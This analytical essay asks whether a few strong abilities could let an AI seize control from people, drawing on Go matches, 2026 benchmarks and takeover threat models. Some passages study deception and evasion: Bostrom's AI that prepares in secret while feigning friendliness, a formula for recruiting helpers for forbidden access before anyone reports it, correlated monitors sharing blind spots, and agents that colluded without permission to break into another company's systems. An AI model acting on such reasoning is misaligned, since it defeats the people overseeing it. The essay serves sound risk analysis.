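A game's rules determine which abilities matter, and even a small change to them can favour the other side. Hsu reports that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player, but that a win at normal tournament speed took another 11 years. The grandmaster Viswanathan Anand lost 4.5–1.5 to a program in fast games and beat the same program 1.5–0.5 at normal speed. Both sides had the same abilities throughout, but the machine's speed mattered more when there was less time. In a contest for control, no organiser sets the time limit, and each side can try to set a pace that suits it.

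Games also have one agreed measure of success. The first attacker Wang's team trained exploited this to win. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass and end the game while a few hopeless enemy stones were still in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally remove such stones before counting, but under the computer rules the stones cancelled the territory, so KataGo lost. Countries and species have no final count, and a side that loses by one measure can keep competing on others.

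Players usually can't bring in outside resources either, but a recent match shows how much these can matter. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with two extra stones at the start. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the stones and extra thinking time were meant to make the chances roughly equal, because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

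Shin lost the first game. In the second he used a long opening sequence to settle much of the board early, avoided fights where he could, and won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), which also credits his avoidance of fighting. He won both games by keeping part of the 17-point lead he started with. KataGo won back about 12 of those points in the second game and about 5 in the third, though part of that may reflect Shin's caution, since a player who is ahead can give up points for safety.

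In a contest for control, both sides can look for such advantages. An AI system that lacked a skill could pay someone who had it or use another program, whereas KataGo had no way to get an amateur's help with the ring. People would start with nearly all the land, money and power stations, and could switch many machines off. A player with a large enough head start can beat a more skilful opponent. But an AI system outside a game might be able to gain more money and computers, whereas Shin's opponent could not gain extra stones or thinking time during the match.

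## AI models of 2026: superhuman at some tasks, weak at others

The strongest AI models of late 2026 have solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for generations, but they often invent answers to factual questions and misunderstand what their users want. Unlike the Go program KataGo, they can each do many kinds of work, including mathematics, programming and running a small shop. They are therefore a better test than game programs of how much a machine with obvious weaknesses can achieve with a few strong abilities.

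### Famous problems solved

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations, used by aircraft designers and weather forecasters, describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The proof shows that they can if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, this was one of six remaining problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

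OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company did it with *agents*, AI models that work through a task by themselves and can use tools such as computer code. Staff divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. Some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first settled a similar question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them that result, and passed useful ideas between groups.

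The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If all 10,000 agents had worked the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

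The controversy is about where the ideas came from. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but not whether the proof is correct.

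Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Alpöge has since worked with Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Publicly available models are also very strong at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

### One model with two scores

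Until recently, the same company's models did much worse at simple puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of these games in March 2026 for the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI learns new things. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to work out what each move does, then plan a way to win. The score depends on finishing and on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

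People can solve every game in the set. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, also solved them all in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, scoring 100%, but it scored only 70.3% in the standard setup. Faisal reports a larger difference for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in an adapted setup and 49.8% in the standard one.

Only the *harness* changed between the two tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model, which determines what tools the model can use and what information it retains between requests. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, like a person who forgets all their thinking after each move and has only a notepad to go by. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records.

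ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the missing memory mattered for the previous version. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. In the adapted harness it never fell below 96.7%, even with extra reasoning switched off. Astra could evidently work out the games, but it had trouble mainly with keeping track of what it had already learned.

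Which score to use depends on the question. The standard score compares models on equal terms, but the adapted score better indicates what a model could achieve in practice, since anyone with a serious use for it would let it keep its memory. The same choice arose over whether to count a bloodhound's nose among its handler's abilities.

Although people can solve every game, a given person may not be able to. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, and GPT-6.2 Astra's scores come from a different set of games. But 70.3% is probably at least as good as an ordinary person would score.

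### Guessing, misunderstanding and handling objects

A more persistent weakness is that models guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions on many topics and measures how often they give an answer when they don't know the right one. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knew more of the answers. The firm has found rates as low as 4% among leading models.

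Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first also gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, or about 24 questions, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. The second gives wrong answers to only 4% of them, or about two questions, and declines to answer the rest. The second model is far more useful to someone who can't check the answers.

GPT-6.2 Astra also has trouble with instructions. In his review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the model as having very high intelligence but very low wisdom. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted, and that it often does more than anyone asked. This is the judgement of one reviewer, who follows new models closely, but he reports that most of the feedback from other users was also negative.

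Physical tasks are harder to classify as a strength or a weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' trial test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, with a score of 79. The firm is adding more difficult tasks because the best models can already do most of the basic ones. On Ember-0, another robotics test, Astra scored 41%, according to Mowshowitz. That is about twice the previous record but well below its scores in mathematics. Neither result comes with a human score, but most people can do simple physical tasks, such as picking up a cup, without special training.

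### Where jaggedness comes from

*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of an AI system's abilities compared with a person's. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, discussed the term in an October 2025 talk, published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. She said it came from a study co-written by the management professor Ethan Mollick, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped to popularise it. She described a line through tasks that seem about equally difficult to people. AI can do some of them very easily and cannot do others at all, so the boundary of what it can do zigzags across the line.

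Her examples show how strange a model's mix of abilities can be. In 2024 the best models could answer about half the questions on a PhD-level test, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Anthropic later let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. But it showed little interest when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

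Training explains much of this. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best where a computer can easily and reliably check whether an attempt succeeded. Tests can check a program, and Lean can check a proof. Nobody has a comparable check for business strategy, where it may take years to find out what worked. Toner's more everyday example is planning several children's summer around camps, reviews and their friends' plans, which doesn't take great intellect but is hard to score.

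She adds that models do better when everything they need to know fits into text. A programmer can paste in a whole code base, but her colleague who manages grants at Georgetown has to know which guidance is out of date, which awkward website to use, and who to call when something goes wrong. Hardly any of this is written down in one place.

Opponents also make AI performance uneven. A scientist's AI assistant works with people who want it to succeed, whereas a military system faces someone trying to make it fail, as Pelrine did with KataGo. Finally, models learn far more about mental work than physical work. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds they don't quite work, and tries again. Toner doubts that an AI system without years of such tinkering could advise him as well as an experienced colleague could, even over a video call.

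An AI model's abilities look uneven only relative to some standard, usually human abilities. Human abilities would look just as uneven measured against a machine's. People easily recognise a friend in a crowd but find it very hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers, although a computer needs far less computation to multiply the numbers than to recognise the friend.

### Whether the gaps will fill

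Many people in the field expect jaggedness to disappear. Toner's main example is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and continues in a straight line to an automated AI researcher. People who hold this view often argue that once AI can do AI research, it can find and fix its own weaknesses. Companies could then use it as a "drop-in remote worker" that does everything a person working from home does.

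Toner accepts that these people may be right and that AI may eventually beat humans at most or all things. But she argues that if some abilities arrive much earlier than others before then, their order will affect who gains power and what people can do about it, and that AI could be highly disruptive while still bad at important tasks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the gaps will last.

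Since her talk, ARC-AGI-3 has become a striking example of a gap closing. The table leaves out results from adapted harnesses, so its scores are more comparable with each other than those behind the 0-to-100% rise that headlines suggest. The scores come from Henry and colleagues, ARC Prize's *Results* and its analysis of GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal.

| 2026 | Model | Score in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
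| March | Best models at launch | under 1% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Before the launch, the test's designers expected that AI would still need many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. But with its memory preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that the prediction now holds only for brute-force methods.

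This is good evidence that a weakness can vanish quickly even when it looks fundamental. It is weaker evidence about the weaknesses Toner had in mind, because each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and an automatic score, and she would expect rapid progress on such tasks. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and does not call Astra AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called Astra impressive, though he is a long-standing critic of such models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he expects it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. In an earlier article, *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, which means judging a whole by one of its parts.

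Nearly every benchmark has this problem. To track a weakness over time, researchers have to score it, and developers can train on any task that is easily scored. Published scores therefore tend to cover the gaps that are easiest to close, and nobody has charted progress on tasks like handling Georgetown's grants.

The lack of a clear measure of long-term strategy is also a problem for the idea that automated research would fix every weakness. An AI researcher trying to make models better at long-term strategy would still need a way to tell whether they had improved, and faster research would not by itself provide one. The AI researcher might find one, since people learn to organise events from a few dozen attempts and vague feedback.

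Some weaknesses have persisted or returned. According to ARC Prize, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol did 14 points worse than its predecessor at answering questions about software because it left out key facts more often. Mowshowitz had thought that models had stopped misreading users until GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

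### Weaknesses that last for months or for millennia

Human weaknesses have been far more stable. Human bodies changed very little over thousands of years, and people made up for their poor sense of smell and weak muscles with dogs, spears and engines.

AI developers can also compensate for a model's weaknesses, or they can change the model itself. Anyone relying on AI's inability to learn an unfamiliar game could have done so for about six months, from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 to that of GPT-6 Astra. Some weaknesses take longer to fix, such as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. But AI's limits change much faster than humans' do, so a safety plan that depends on what AI cannot do needs frequent checking.

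Almost everyone has a poor sense of smell compared with a tracking dog, but AI weaknesses vary from model to model. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, for example. A company can therefore give each part of a job to the model that does it best. Copies of one model, however, tend to fail in the same places, whereas ten thousand people would bring different experience to a problem, and one of them might notice what the rest had missed.

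### Getting round a bottleneck

A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck can cost. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast as people. The project as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI does 90% of a 100-day project a hundred times as fast, those 90 days shrink to less than one, but the other 10 remain. The whole project goes about 9 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 10 times as fast, because people's share would still take 10 days. An essay on GPT-6 Astra in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge applies this idea to society. It argues that a superhuman AI could prove conjectures and still remain "a bot inside your screen", because people would take many years to reorganise the world around it.

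Large numbers of copies can overcome some bottlenecks. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will almost certainly fail alone. If a thousand such agents work independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and with 10,000 the chance is more than 99.99%. OpenAI's agents shared ideas, so this calculation only roughly describes what they did, but it shows why a large number of agents can make up for each one's lack of skill.

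The calculation works only if someone can recognise the right answer. The proof checker Lean can pick out one valid proof among 10,000 attempts, but if nobody can test 10,000 business strategies, one chosen at random still has a one in a thousand chance of success. Copies are also useless if they all share a blind spot that gives them no chance of success, and they help little when each step has to wait for the one before, as in an experiment where cells take a month to grow.

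Tools can make up for poor memory and unreliable calculation. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, it built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Much weaker models can also benefit. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) shrank an open model to run on a single graphics card. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, though the conditions were different. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, not to the files alone.

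Toner expects teams of humans and AI, often called *centaurs*, to remain important for a long time because people can make up for what the AI does badly. The Navier–Stokes project worked partly this way. The agents found the proof, but OpenAI's staff chose the problems, noticed that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising one, and moved agents to it. Nobody tested whether the agents would have made those choices themselves.

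Those helpers wanted the project to succeed. An AI system trying to gain control over people could use copies and tools in the same way, but it would have to find helpers who did not know what they were helping with, or did not mind. This would be easier the better the system could persuade, pay or deceive people, and it would matter less the more of the work the system could do without them.

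## Proposed lists of abilities that would let an AI take control

Several writers have tried to list the abilities that would let an AI system take power from people. These lists make it easier to test the claim that a few decisive abilities are enough, because researchers can measure how good AI systems are at, for example, persuasion or hacking.

### Three lists

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known list. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to one chapter of the book, he named six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control:

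- Intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent.
- Strategising, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation, to win support and escape human control.
- Hacking, to steal computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research, to create weapons or surveillance.
- Economic productivity, to earn money for everything else.

In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. It gradually takes over most of that work and develops any superpowers it lacked. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and later carries out its plan openly.

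Sotala (2018), in the post *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that people who focus on superintelligence could overlook an AI that has the abilities needed for a takeover but is unimpressive at everything else. He calls these abilities *crucial capabilities* and discusses three that could do great damage: social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He says there are doubtless others. In the chapter that the post summarises, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that such abilities could appear at any stage between today's narrow AI and superintelligence.

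*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines an AI system as having *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together.

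Carlsmith's argument also requires the system to make and carry out plans, and to understand what it could gain from power over people. A calculator does neither. The Go program AlphaGo does plan, but it models only the board, so it cannot consider what would happen if someone switched it off.

| Ability | Bostrom | Sotala | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
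| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Science and technology | Yes | Biological warfare only | Yes |
| Strategy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Making money | Yes | No | As business strategy |
| Improving AI | Yes | As a separate route to power | As part of science |

All three lists include persuasion and hacking, and none includes strength, keen senses or skilled hands.

Sotala's list is also meant to cover disasters that fall short of a takeover. He distinguishes a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for one large enough to allow complete world domination, from a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to threaten ten million or more deaths. Whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal already has a major strategic advantage without superhuman intelligence. Only a decisive advantage amounts to dominance, since an AI could kill millions of people without gaining control over the survivors.

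### Whether one ability could be enough

None of the three writers says that a single ability alone would give an AI control. Bostrom comes closest, because he thinks an AI could use one narrow skill to develop others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself better social skills.

Commenters in the reading group debated whether only intelligence amplification could start this process. One suggested in *Superintelligence 8* that an extremely persuasive AI could get human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with plenty of money and ordinary social skills could probably do the same. Either AI would be making up for an ability it lacked, as people made up for their weaker bodies by using planning to make spears.

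An AI can also fail to convert one ability into another. A commenter imagined an AI that could only trade shares, but traded well enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. Another replied that, rather than let this happen, the world would close the stock markets for good and make buyers sign on paper in person. The AI's trading ability would then be useless. Persuasion and hacking are harder to prevent, since people cannot stop talking to each other or easily give up computers.

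### How large a lead an AI would need

The lists look similar but set very different standards. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, whereas Carlsmith requires only that the AI outperform the best individuals.

The size of the gap between these standards depends on the task. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace points out that if no single mathematician can solve a problem, society as a whole may be unable to solve it either. An AI slightly better than the best mathematician could then surpass everyone. But the gap is large when people can combine their efforts. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant scientist.

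Sotala adds that the level of ability an AI would need depends on the defenders. Skill at biological warfare, for instance, is less dangerous if the world can defend itself well against disease. A fixed score on a test of attacking ability is therefore not enough to determine whether a system is dangerous.

Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise. He chose it to include systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any level of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If he had to be more precise, he would pick the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he does not think AI must reach that point to be dangerous. His definition is a reason to take a system seriously, but it only weakly supports the claim that a few abilities would be enough for the system to take control.

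### Persuasion

Of the listed abilities, persuasion is the one on which AI and skilled people have been compared most directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

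| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong advantages. They included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

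The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The AI apparently made up for having no better arguments than a champion debater by making far more of them, much as Deep Blue made up for weaker judgement by searching more positions.

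Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers' company had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

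This evidence probably meets Carlsmith's standard for one kind of persuasion, a text conversation between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians or experienced negotiators, who might do better, and they paid people to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

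Covert persuasion appears to be much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved an average of 0.034 standard deviations, enough to move someone with the median opinion past little more than 1% of other people. One openly persuasive conversation had about ten times the effect.

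The low figure is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who seldom raised the topic. This makes it a fair estimate of what such a chatbot would achieve in ordinary use, but it may understate the effect of covert arguments on people who read them. An AI that had to hide its aims would face the same difficulty, because pushing hard would risk notice and staying quiet would have little effect.

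In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful in practice as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He finds no evidence of them. Such influence could be hard to detect, but large effects on elections would be difficult to miss. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that one reason practice differs from experiments is that mass persuasion often depends more on reaching people than on how persuasive each message is. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects influence to be harder to achieve in the real world. He distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which works by deception. The experiments mostly concern persuasion, while Bostrom and Sotala list manipulation.

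An AI seeking control might need only a few well-placed helpers, and average changes in opinion say little about that. Suppose it contacts engineers one at a time and asks for forbidden access. Each agrees with probability p, reports the request with probability r, or ignores it. If it can keep asking, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is

p / (p + r)

If 1% of the people an AI approaches would agree to its request and 20% would report it, the AI has about a 5% chance of getting an agreement before it is reported. If it disguises the request so well that only 1% report it, its chance rises to 50%. Making many attempts doesn't help, because each failure might alert people. The AI's ability to avoid suspicion is at least as important as its ability to persuade.

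### Hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

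An attacker who doesn't already know of a flaw must find one before exploiting it, so weakness at finding flaws could be a bottleneck. It would be only a partial one, because attackers can also exploit flaws that others have found but nobody has fixed.

The seven-month figure compares the model with earlier models, so it doesn't show how the model would do against defenders. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws in their own systems. If they have it several months before attackers do and repair what they find, a more capable model could even make those systems safer. To take control, an AI system would need a lead over defenders who had AI of their own. Epoch's review shows that an ability on all three lists can arrive sooner than the trend suggests, but it doesn't establish such a lead.

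### AI research

Intelligence amplification could matter most, because an AI that could improve AI would not need to start with the other abilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

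This is evidence of a feedback loop, but Grace points out that such a loop can be fast or slow. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one requires the same amount of work, they take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, so any number of them would fit into 24 months. If each requires twice as much work as the one before, every improvement takes 12 months.

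A single doubling of speed is not enough to tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, on which AI models tend to improve fastest, so it may not apply to strategy. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up.

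People still choose Anthropic's goals and own its computers. So far, the faster research has added to the company's power, and an AI would gain from it only if it could influence what the research produced.

### Hands, factories and electricity

An AI with the abilities on any of the three lists would still have a physical weakness, because it depends on people to make its chips, guard its buildings and operate the power stations that supply its electricity. An AI that wiped out humanity before it had robots able to do this work would soon stop running. People do not depend on gorillas in this way, since they can feed themselves without gorillas' help.

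A defender of the lists can reply that powerful people also depend on others to do physical work. A dictator does not repair power lines, and a company's owner may never enter its factories. Bostrom's list includes economic productivity partly because money buys labour, and an AI that could hire or trick people would not need to do the physical work itself.

People might also hand over control willingly. Sotala describes companies that put AI in charge because it is profitable or because their competitors have done so. In another of his scenarios, the AI officially only gives advice, but the advice has always been right and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. The people in such a company would still be physically able to act against the AI or switch it off, but they would seldom do either.

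The objection is strong against a sudden takeover that removes people, but much weaker against a gradual one in which people keep the machines running. Even in a gradual takeover, the AI would be in danger as long as enough workers could refuse to cooperate. Better robots would reduce that danger, so skill at physical work probably belongs on a list of abilities needed for lasting control, even if an AI could begin taking control without it.

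### People with AI tools

Unlike gorillas, who had only their own bodies to use against people, people would have other AI systems to use against a hostile AI. Grace therefore argues that an AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools. An AI artist released in 2022 would have worked much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than a person using an image generator in 2022. If people keep getting each new ability as a tool, an independent AI may never have an overwhelming lead.

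One reader commented on Grace's article that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems working together will be better than a person working with one, and that the person would only slow the work down. Grace accepts that independent AI would be better at rapid exchanges, but she thinks people with tools could do about as well at large, important tasks, where a short delay makes little difference.

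Which of them is right depends on the speed of the contest. Suppose a conflict consists of 1,000 moves, and a person needs 90 seconds to approve each one that their AI suggests. Approval alone takes 25 hours, while an AI acting on its own at one move a second finishes in about 17 minutes. Those 25 hours matter little if the conflict lasts for years, but if it lasts an afternoon, people must let their AI act without approval and trust it.

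People also control much of how AI develops, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith considers this the most important difference between the two cases, though he adds that people's control may be inadequate. Even so, it is an advantage that a list of an AI's abilities cannot include.

### AI systems that check one another

Some people expect AI to consist of many specialised systems, each better at its own task than any general system would be. No single system would have every ability on the lists, and some systems could monitor others. Carlsmith similarly expects dangerous systems to exist alongside many others, which may help people manage the risk.

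The value of such checks depends on how independent they are. Suppose each of three monitors catches 80% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss a harmful action 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they all miss the same 20%, so the second and third add nothing.

AI systems could also cooperate when they are supposed to be separate. According to METR, in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated without permission, and many of them helped break into another company's systems. Developers therefore cannot assume their agents will stay isolated, though the incident does not show that AI systems would unite against people.

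Competition between AI systems could help people or harm them. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AIs with dangerous abilities act early, despite poor chances of success, because a stronger rival might soon appear. People contain them, but only after catastrophic damage. People would learn about the danger from an early failure of this kind, and a small one might lead to much better defences.

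### Power that comes from society

Grace is among those who think humans owe their power mainly to shared knowledge and cooperation, not to individual intelligence. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans.

A person twice as clever as everyone else earns a larger share of what society already makes, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good. An AI might similarly sell its work, but the money would normally go to its owner. The AI might also have no legal right to property, and people might distrust it. Grace notes that clever people do not run the world, citing estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average intelligence.

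Comparing people with each other may understate what a much larger difference in ability could do. Grace doubts this, because the best human chess players are already far ahead of mediocre ones. But individuals are still a poor guide to AI, because even a clever person cannot make ten thousand copies of themselves. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, her explanation of human success gives less reason to worry about a few isolated geniuses and more reason to worry about a large, well-coordinated group of AI systems.

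She also questions how much room for improvement there is. Nobody can win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who plays correctly, and even a very intelligent machine probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Brilliant AI prosecutors might face brilliant AI defence lawyers. She guesses that many tasks do leave a lot of room for improvement, but knows of no proof that the tasks that bring power are among them.

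Grace's final comparison is with corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to take part or report what they see. That would not apply to a company run entirely by AI. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

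### Which abilities to measure

In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to give the models good aims. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

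This kind of judgement can become outdated as models improve. If models were two years from becoming dangerous at the old rate of progress, they would be only one year away at the doubled rate that METR estimated a month later. That estimate is for well-specified tasks, so the abilities that matter may be improving more slowly, but only measuring them would show whether they are.

The most useful abilities to measure are possible bottlenecks that an AI could not work around. Failing to pick up a cup is weak evidence of safety if the AI can pay someone to do it. Failing to follow a plan for more than a few days would be much better evidence, because a long takeover would require sustained planning, and a helper hired to supply it would have to understand the plan. An average score over hundreds of unrelated tasks would hide such a weakness.

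For the same reason, "human-level AI" is a poor threshold for danger. The term usually means AI that matches people at nearly everything, and both Carlsmith and Sotala think an AI could be dangerous before then. AI will probably be far better than people at other things for years before it reaches human level at its weakest ability.

A simple model shows how early the danger might come. Suppose AI will reach human level at 100 abilities, each at a random time over the next ten years, and that a takeover requires five of them. If n abilities arrive independently in this way, the last of them arrives on average after

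10 × n / (n + 1) years

The last of the 100 abilities arrives after about 9.9 years, and the last of the five needed for takeover after about 8.3. People waiting for human-level AI would therefore be about a year and a half late. If takeover needed only one ability, the average delay would be about five years. But the delay could be close to zero, because the necessary abilities may be among the slowest to arrive. Long-term strategy is a likely candidate, since developers have no quick way to score it.

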